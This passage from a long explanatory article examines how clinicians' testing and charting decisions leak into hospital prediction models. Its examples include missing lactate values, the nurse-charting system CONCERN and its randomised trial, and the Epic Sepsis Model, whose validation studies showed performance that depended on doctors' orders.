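log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (lactate high) + b₂ × (lactate missing).

Training sets b₂ to about −1.25, so the odds of death for a patient without a test are 0.29 times those for a patient with a normal result. The model now predicts a 40% risk of death for a high result, 6.7% for a normal result and 2% for no test. All three figures are correct as long as the doctors keep ordering lactate the same way.

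Finally, some methods based on decision trees can handle missing values without filling them in. A decision tree sorts patients through questions, such as whether lactate is above a certain level. At each question, a program such as XGBoost tries sending the patients without a value down each branch and keeps the direction that fits the training labels better. In the example, this can produce the same three predictions as the indicator. But the model has no separate column for missingness, so a doctor reviewing it would find no weight like b₂ to question or change.

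### What recent comparisons found

Imputation can be safe even when missingness is informative. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, considers a model trained only on patients who had a particular test. If doctors choose whom to test using only inputs the model also has, such as age and heart rate, the selection does not bias its predictions for untested patients. Bias can arise when doctors also respond to signs of illness that the model lacks, such as cold, mottled skin. Delord proves that imputing the test result from the available inputs does not remove this bias.

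Delord illustrates the result with 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors measured lactate in the first 24 hours of 50.6% of the stays, and 18.4% of these patients died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of the rest. Delord trained a model without lactate on the tested patients and applied it to the untested ones. It predicted that 12.3% of them would die, about two percentage points too many. When he added lactate to the model and imputed it for the untested patients, the predictions were again two points too high. Imputation made the larger model usable for everyone but did not remove the error, and a user who saw a complete set of inputs would have little reason to suspect it. Delord recommends recalibrating predictions separately for patients with and without the test.

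Missing indicators use the information that imputation discards, though the gain can be small. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) predicted bloodstream infections linked to central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein. The data covered 30,862 periods with a line at a Belgian hospital, 970 of which led to an infection. At its best, the model with missing indicators reached a mean AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling in medians and 0.768 for estimating missing values by regression. Combining indicators with more complex imputation raised the best figure only to 0.783.

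In Belgium, Gao and colleagues trained and tested their models on random portions of the same two years of data. This design favours indicators, because ordering habits are the same in both portions. They warn that a model with indicators could be less reliable elsewhere or later if those habits differ.

Using the pattern of missing values in more detail requires more data. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, tried to predict hospital admission for 707 patients from ten measures of long-term bodily stress. One of their methods fits a separate model to each of the 16 combinations of missing measures, the rarest of which occurred in a single patient. The separate models seemed to do better on the patients used to fit them, but this advantage disappeared on patients held back from the fitting.

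Other developers try to hide the doctors' choices from the model. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, used blood tests from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict 162 complications over the following two years. They kept only 39 routine tests, imputed every missing value and marked all the values as present. The model therefore could not tell which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day.

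A model that received only information such as how many days had any tests and how far apart those days were reached a mean AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. That is nearly two-thirds of the distance from chance to the full model's score. Lübberstedt and colleagues write that availability and timing are "part of the signal, not a nuisance to remove". They also point out that laboratories run many tests as fixed panels. A sodium value often means only that someone ordered the panel, so it is weak evidence that the doctor was worried about sodium.

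### When a selective test becomes routine

Suppose the invented hospital adds lactate to the standard blood panel for every emergency patient. The next 1,000 patients are like the first 1,000, receive the same treatment, and die in the same numbers. The hospital keeps using the model with the indicator.

| Patient looks | Lactate | Patients | Deaths | Actual risk | Predicted before the change | Predicted after the change |
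|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | High | 80 | 32 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Ill | Normal | 120 | 8 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Well | High | 40 | 4 | 10% | 2% (no test) | 40% |
| Well | Normal | 760 | 12 | 1.6% | 2% (no test) | 6.7% |

Before the change, the model correctly predicted 56 deaths in total. Now it predicts about 107. For the 760 patients who look well and have a normal lactate, that result more than triples the predicted risk. In the training data, only patients who worried a doctor had normal results, and the model still treats a normal result as a sign of that worry.

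If the hospital sends an alert whenever the predicted risk exceeds 5%, the number of alerts will rise from 200 to 1,000, one for every patient, and the positive predictive value for death will fall from 20% to 5.6%. But the AUROC will fall only from 0.80 to 0.78, because the model still ranks patients with high lactate above the rest.

Retraining on the new records would correct the predicted risks, to 30% for a high result and 2.3% for a normal one. It would not restore the AUROC, which would stay at 0.78 even though the hospital now has five times as many lactate results. The decision to order the test used to indicate which patients looked ill, and the data no longer contain that information. If the nurses also recorded how each patient looked, a model using both that and the lactate result could reach 0.83.

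The opposite change would be more dangerous. If the laboratory ran out of supplies and stopped measuring lactate, the original model would assign a 2% risk to all 1,000 patients, including the 200 who looked ill, and no alert would fire.

Hospitals can catch such changes early by tracking how often each input is present. A jump in lactate testing from 20% to 100% of patients would show up within days, well before there were enough deaths to check the predictions.

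### Reading nurses' worry from their charting

Nurses' charting, like doctors' orders, can reflect a judgement about the patient. On a ward, nurses must measure and chart vital signs at set times, but they can check a patient more often if they choose. Agniel and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest.

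A team led by Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and Kenrick Cato built an early warning system called CONCERN, for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). It uses patterns in charting to look for signs that nurses are watching a patient more closely, whereas most early warning systems look for abnormal vital signs or laboratory values.

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* sets out the thinking behind the system and why a ward might need it. Nurses write their concerns in many parts of the electronic record, such as comments attached to a vital sign, but colleagues rarely look there. With a paper chart, a worried nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front or circle a value in red. Electronic records offered no equally visible way to raise a concern.

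When a nurse notices a small change in a patient, the nurse begins to check the patient more often, or at unusual times, and these checks leave timestamped entries in the record. CONCERN uses a model trained on past patients to convert the frequency and timing of the entries into a risk score, which it updates every hour. The whole care team can see the score, including doctors who have not spoken to the nurse. Rossetti said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs".

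This partly answers Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' objection. A risk score based on a doctor's orders may add nothing when shown to that same doctor, who already has the suspicion. CONCERN conveys nurses' suspicions to doctors. The doctor who decides about treatment or transfer may learn a lot from the score, even if the nurse learns little.

CONCERN depends on nurses charting what they do. Ruth Keller's nurse looked in on her twice and wrote nothing down, so the system would have missed both visits.

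### The randomised trial

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) is a protocol for testing the system in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole hospital units instead of individual patients. This design suits a tool that an entire team uses, because the same nurses and doctors would find it hard to use the score for some patients and ignore it for others. The team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

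The trial covered 74 units in two American healthcare systems and about 60,000 admissions. Some units used CONCERN and the others continued with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients.

Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death. The raw death rates differ by 42%, so the lower figure is presumably adjusted for differences between the groups. Patients in the CONCERN units also had 11.2% shorter stays, a difference of more than half a day on average according to AMIA, the American professional association for medical informatics. Their risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, but their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher.

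Transfers to intensive care may have increased because staff recognised deterioration sooner and moved patients while intensive care could still help. If so, the extra transfers may be how the system saved lives. Some may also have been unnecessary. Either way, a hospital needs enough beds for these patients. Liu, who reviewed the trial for the website JournalFeed, was enthusiastic about the results but advised hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before adopting the system. He also left open whether the findings would hold in ordinary practice.

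The trial is much stronger evidence than an AUROC, but it has limitations. Staff knew whether their unit had the system, which alone might have made them more alert. The trial counted only deaths in hospital, so earlier discharge could have left a few deaths uncounted. It also compared the system with usual care, so it cannot separate the benefit of the nurses' charting pattern from the benefit of giving the team any prominent, regularly updated score.

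*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, points out that the effect of a surveillance system may depend on the whole chain from measurement to treatment, not just on how accurately it detects risk. A hospital with fewer doctors on call at night might benefit less from the same warnings.

The system's developers also emphasise how early it gives warning. According to a news article from the University of Colorado, one of the institutions involved, the system predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than traditional methods (Casey, 2025, *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*). This is the maximum, so the typical lead may be shorter.

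### What automatic charting would change

CONCERN works because charting takes effort. A nurse who makes an extra entry at 3 am has usually interrupted other work to do it. Many hospitals would like to reduce that effort, with good reason. *Automated documentation of vital parameters in wards using portable stations*, a protocol for another trial, cites a study at an American university hospital in which electronic documentation cut the error rate for recorded vital signs from 10% to 4.4%. It also cites evidence that automated documentation gave nurses more time for direct care. Rossetti herself chairs an AMIA initiative to reduce the documentation burden.

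The effect on a system like CONCERN would depend on what the hospital automates. If a nurse still decides when to take a blood pressure and a device only copies the reading into the record, the number of readings would still reflect her concern. The signal might even become clearer, because the recorded times would be more accurate than the ones nurses now enter from memory or leave at the software's default.

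By contrast, a sensor that recorded every patient's pulse every five minutes would give all patients the same number of entries, just as every patient had a lactate result once the invented hospital made the test routine. A model trained on nurses' charting might treat the whole ward as closely watched, or it might ignore the sensor's entries and be left with far fewer made by nurses. The sensor's readings would add physiological detail that a new model could learn from, but they would not show that an experienced nurse was uneasy about a patient whose readings were still normal.

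Nurses could also change how they chart once they know a score depends on it. A nurse who wants a doctor to come might make extra entries to raise the score. That would be a reasonable use of the system, but it would alter the pattern the system learned from. The score could also reinforce itself. If a high score leads nurses to check a patient more often, the extra entries could raise the next score, even though nobody has noticed anything new.

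Hospitals could preserve some of the information by having the software mark which measurements a nurse started and which were scheduled. They could also add a single field where nurses rate how worried they are. That rating would still reflect nurses' concern after the sensors arrived, but nurses would have to find time to enter it, and if it became compulsory every four hours, they might soon fill it in by habit. Before switching to automatic charting, a hospital that uses CONCERN could try the new equipment on a few wards and check whether the scores there still predict which patients deteriorate.

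## The Epic Sepsis Model: alerts that followed the doctors' suspicion

Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but no single test identifies the condition, and its first signs are vague. It is hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

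Epic Systems includes a sepsis model in its record software, which more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. Hundreds of hospitals turned the model on. CONCERN passes on nurses' suspicions by design, whereas Epic said its model was meant to find harder-to-recognise patients whom staff might otherwise miss, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

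### A model trained on bills and orders

Epic developed version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a penalised logistic regression, which uses the same weighted sum as ordinary logistic regression but discourages large weights during training. In one common form, training minimises

average penalty for wrong predictions + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …),

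where a larger λ pushes more of the weights towards zero. This helps when a model has many inputs, because weights that reflect only chance patterns tend to shrink away. It offers no protection against an input that predicts the label well for the wrong reason.

The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8. The inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection.

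The label had a similar problem. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Andrew Wong, then at the University of Michigan, told MedCity News (2021) that the model was "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". His colleague Karandeep Singh added that Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, although clinicians are known to miss cases.

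Antibiotic orders could leak the label because they helped to set the time of sepsis onset and were also an input that raised the score. A model can do very well on such data by detecting that treatment has begun.

Epic had some excuse for its choice of label. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that sepsis has no universally accepted definition, and that Sepsis-3, the current international consensus, did not exist when the company developed version 1.

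### The Michigan validation

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of the model in its information sheet. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this figure using 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had played no part in the model's development. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a sepsis billing code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

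By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model produced alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. If they had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case.

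An alert is most valuable when doctors would otherwise treat sepsis late. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted antibiotics as timely if patients received them before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them received timely antibiotics anyway, leaving 183 whom an alert might have helped. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed also received timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the patients whose treatment was late, and found one such patient for every 38 alerts.

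Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the threshold to their own needs. It also presented the 183 patients as a success. A higher threshold would indeed have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain its fall to 0.63. Singh thought Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its onset.

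Michigan was also a hard place to test the model. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of hospitals, in which version 1 did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. So a hospital could not assume its own results would match either Epic's figure or Michigan's.

### Scores before and after the first order

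The 2021 study counted scores up to the onset of sepsis, but doctors may already have acted by then. An invented set of scores for Ruth Keller illustrates this.

| Time | Event | Score after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 pm | The nurse enters the first vital signs | 3 |
| 7:40 pm | The doctor orders lactate and blood cultures | 5 |
| 8:10 pm | The doctor orders antibiotics | 9 |
| 9:30 pm | Results show organ damage, and Keller meets the sepsis criteria | 14 |
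| Next morning | Keller is in intensive care | 31 |

With a threshold of 6, the alert fires just after the antibiotic order. A validation that uses every score before 9:30 pm will count it as a successful warning, 80 minutes early. But the doctor learns nothing from it, having treated Keller for suspected sepsis since 7:40 pm.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how often clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis before the patient met the criteria for it. It covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, some of which fell within the period of the 2021 study. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 (4.9%). The 2024 paper counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the hospitalisations with sepsis,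 at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The earliest order was most often the lactate test.

They then took each patient's highest score within three different windows.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
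| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has little practical meaning because it counts high scores in patients who already had sepsis as correct predictions. The 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so a hospital could have matched the alerts' positive predictive value by picking patients at random.

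Kamran and colleagues also tested each kind of order separately. The AUROC was 0.53 when they counted only predictions made before the blood culture, and 0.61 when they counted only those made before the order for fluids, almost the same as with no restriction on treatment. Doctors give fluids for many reasons but tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect a serious infection, so the AUROC fell most for the order that most clearly reflected their suspicion.

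### Less data early in the stay

Any model might do worse earlier in a patient's stay, because less information is available. When doctors placed the first of the four orders, the typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. The illness had also had less time to affect the vital signs.

Kamran and colleagues first sorted the patients with sepsis into five groups by the number of orders placed before treatment began. In every group, Epic's model did worse on predictions made before the first sign of treatment than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria, though the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. The researchers also built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from the current stay.

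| | Before sepsis criteria | Before any sign of treatment | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The baseline model never had antibiotic orders, so losing them cannot explain its fall of 0.09. That fall suggests that more than half of the drop in Epic's AUROC could reflect the harder task of predicting earlier. The remaining 0.06 is only a rough estimate of what Epic's model lost because it relied on doctors' actions. The two models differed in other ways, and nursing scores can themselves reflect a nurse's concern.

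The scoring method may also have lowered both results. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so many had little time to reach a high score before the first order. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, and those who never had one of the four orders could contribute their highest score from the whole stay. The maximum of many scores tends to be higher than the maximum of a few, so this difference could push an AUROC below 0.5 even if the model's scores were random.

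The 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that version 1 had learned only to detect doctors' suspicion, but better evidence of how useful the model was. Whether the cause was leakage or a lack of early data, it flagged only one in five sepsis cases before doctors acted. Kamran and colleagues connect this with an earlier study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the alerts. TechTarget describes a study of five other hospitals in which version 1 was also less timely than two much older checklists.

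### Suspicion inside the definition of sepsis

Replacing billing codes with clinical criteria makes a label more consistent, but it doesn't remove the doctors' judgement. The Sepsis-3 definition requires evidence of suspected infection and of organ dysfunction. In a database, researchers have to infer both. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, use the following rules:

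1. A clinician orders a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient receives at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.
2. The patient's SOFA score, which grades the function of several organs, worsens by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

A patient whose organs are failing from an infection that nobody suspects will not meet the first rule. If the model flags this patient and the staff ignore the alert, the validation will count it as a false alarm. If the staff respond by ordering a culture and antibiotics, the same patient may be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant change in the number of sepsis cases after hospitals began using version 2, which suggests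 that the alerts were not causing many patients to be labeled as sepsis cases.

Other definitions of sepsis select different patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three of them to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They tested version 2 of the model, which they had trained locally on the Sepsis-3 label.

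| Definition | Main use | Start of sepsis in the study | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting to Medicare | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Sepsis-3 yielded about two and a half times as many cases as SEP-1. The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1, even though it wasn't trained on that label. This may be because SEP-1 depends largely on vital signs and laboratory values, which are also inputs to the model. Sepsis-3 defines onset as the time of a culture or an antibiotic, so predicting onset perfectly would mean predicting when a doctor was about to act.

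Even a prediction made before the onset of sepsis may come too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions drawn from eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics (*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 2025). On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that perfectly predicted the onset four hours ahead would therefore have prompted treatment, on average, three hours later than these clinicians wanted.

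All eight patients in the survey had sepsis, so it did not measure how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated. Reading a case description is also easier than noticing a change on a busy ward. In the hospital records Kamran and colleagues studied, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria, though a quarter of the orders came more than 11 hours before. That study used a different definition of sepsis, so its figures cannot be compared directly with the survey's.

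Developers who want a better label could ask clinicians to review past cases and mark when treatment should have started. The label would then match the treatment decision, but the review would take many hours of expert work, and reviewers would sometimes disagree. The label would still depend on what they could find in the record.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. The training label now uses the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic recommends that each hospital train the model on its own records before using it. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, version 2 relies less on antibiotic orders. The inputs still include medications and procedures,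 along with vital signs, laboratory values, diagnoses and nurses' assessments.

Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had trained it on local data. Their paper, published in February 2026, compares the model's performance before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria with its performance before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

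| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and it did worse than version 2 at every site, including before the first order. This is the best available comparison of the two versions. The much lower figures for version 1 in the earlier Michigan studies came from hospitalised patients only, whereas the 2026 data include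 emergency patients who went home, many of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

Version 2 also produces many false alarms. For every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, a threshold with 60% sensitivity would produce roughly 25 correct alerts and 165 false ones, and would miss 16 cases. If staff assessed the patient after each high score, they would need 21 to 35 assessments to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, depending on the hospital. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

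The table's last row covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if there is no blood count, since the scores vary too much. These patients made up nearly a third of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model could not reliably warn of sepsis in any of them.

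The scores do not transfer between hospitals. A threshold of 14 gave 60% sensitivity at Michigan, but Emory needed a threshold of 37 for the same sensitivity. A hospital that copied another's threshold could overwhelm its staff with alerts or miss most of its sepsis cases.

Many hospitals have yet to switch to version 2. In May 2025, 125 healthcare organisations used version 1 and 78 used version 2, according to Epic figures cited by Dutta and colleagues. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1, according to Wong and colleagues.

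### Why two studies disagree about lactate

Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test on version 2. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC did not fall when they left out scores after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they left out scores after the first lactate order. Wong and colleagues also tested lactate separately, and their AUROC fell by at most 0.02.

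The difference between the studies comes partly from how they time the onset of sepsis. In Dutta's study, Sepsis-3 begins at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so excluding scores after those orders removes almost nothing from the main analysis. The unchanged AUROC is therefore not evidence that the model works without signs of suspicion. A lactate order can come before onset, so excluding scores after it is the only informative test of the three under that definition. Wong and colleagues started from the time when a patient had met the full criteria, then moved it to the first order for each patient with sepsis.

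The choice of patients probably explains more. In Dutta's lactate analysis, the AUROC fell but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The AUPRC is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, and for a model that guesses at random, it equals the share of patients who have the condition. Losing useful information should lower both measures, so the rise in AUPRC suggests that the mix of patients had changed, most likely because the analysis now covered mainly patients for whom a doctor had ordered lactate.

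In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 30 have sepsis, and doctors order lactate for all 30 and for 170 others who look ill. Just before the order, the model gives a high score to 18 of the patients with sepsis and to 51 of the 170 others. It also gives a high score to 40 of the 800 patients who look well.

| Patients compared | High scores without sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
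|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 91 of 970 | 0.75 | 17% |
| The 200 with a lactate order | 51 of 170 | 0.65 | 26% |

The model and its scores are the same in both rows. The AUROC is lower in the second row because that row excludes the 800 patients who look well, most of whom the model ranks correctly. The positive predictive value is higher because sepsis is more common among the remaining patients.

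Dutta's results for other groups fit this explanation. Among patients triage nurses had put in the most urgent category, 18.2% had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.74 and the AUPRC was 0.34. These figures are close to those in the lactate analysis, although here nobody had removed any scores because of treatment.

If this reading is right, the two studies measure different things. Wong's figures of 0.80 to 0.90 describe how well version 2 separates patients who will develop sepsis from everyone else who comes to the hospital, including people with minor injuries. Doctors can do much of that sorting unaided. The 0.75 is closer to version 2's performance among patients who already worry a doctor, where doctors would find help more useful. Dutta and colleagues write in their discussion that they found no significant degradation before clinical recognition, which is hard to reconcile with their own lactate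 figure unless they attributed that figure to a change in the patients.

Neither result suggests that version 2 depends on doctors' orders as heavily as version 1 did. Wong's analysis would have shown a drop like the one from 0.62 to 0.47. Dutta's system also ran the model silently, so alerts could not have influenced the labels, and the model's overall AUROC there was within the range of Wong's four sites.

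### Counting patients or counting alerts

All of these headline figures use one score per patient, usually the highest, but staff on a ward get a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the model, without local training, both per patient and per prediction across 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston.

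Measured per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. For the second method, the researchers took the highest score from the past two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

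The per-patient method makes the model look better than it is. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any false alarms on earlier days. They could choose that window only because they knew when sepsis began, which a nurse would not know in advance. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to trigger a false alert.

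The hour-by-hour figure is unusually low, however. For individual scores, Dutta reported an AUROC of 0.84 with a time limit of 8 hours, and Wong reported 0.75 to 0.85 with a limit of 12 hours. Local training may account for some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues' method may also have lowered their figure, because they calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Nearly three-quarters of their sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model that gives higher scores early in the stay would do better in a pooled analysis. It gets no such advantage in an hourly analysis, which compares only patients who have been in hospital equally long.

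Many hospitals silence an alert for some hours after it first fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the average AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had blocked the alerts that would have mattered. Without silencing, staff may stop responding to alerts. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026.

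### Alerts and patients' survival

Whether an alert helps patients depends on more than its accuracy, because even a crude one can help if it gets someone to the bedside. There is little evidence on whether Epic's model helps patients. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues (2023), in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on version 1. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes. If greater awareness of sepsis led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even if treatment hadn't improved.

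In a randomised project at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to care with an alert from Epic's model, sent to both the doctors and a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. The pharmacist could prepare the drugs and press for a decision, so the project measured the combined effect of the alert and the pharmacist.

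The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, also depended on a clinician's response. Clinicians who received an alert assessed the patient and recorded whether they agreed. The system's developers had worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for severity and other differences.

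The October 2026 commentary calls this study a trial and credits clinical co-design as a major factor in the system's success. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to a prompt response. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with clearer symptoms, or on shifts with more staff, and either could improve survival. The adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the record.

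The SCREEN trial did use random assignment. Arabi and colleagues tested an electronic alert on 45 wards in five Saudi Arabian hospitals between 2019 and 2021, and published the results online in December 2024. The alert ran silently on every ward at first, then groups of five wards switched to visible alerts every two months, in random order. According to Critical Care Reviews, the researchers chose ordinary wards because deterioration there can be subtle and staff may record observations only intermittently.

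The alert used a short checklist called quick SOFA, not machine learning. The checklist covers fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. None of these is a doctor's order, so the alert could not fire merely because a doctor had started treatment. But someone had to notice that a patient was confused, as Keller's daughter did on that Saturday evening, and record it.

Patients on wards with visible alerts had about a 15% lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* suggests that better communication between nurses and doctors after an alert may have contributed. It also reports more kidney replacement therapy, more emergency calls for cardiac arrest and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, on the wards with alerts. Some of these increases may be consequences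 of treating more patients early. Staff could have carried habits from wards with alerts to wards without them, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the true one.

SCREEN, like the CONCERN trial, found fewer deaths, but neither trial can separate the effect of accurate prediction from the effect of prompting a conversation. Version 2 of Epic's model discriminates better than quick SOFA, according to Wong and colleagues, but neither they nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether its alerts save lives. A hospital that already runs version 2 silently could find out by making the alerts visible on a few randomly chosen wards at a time, as the Saudi hospitals did.

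## X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

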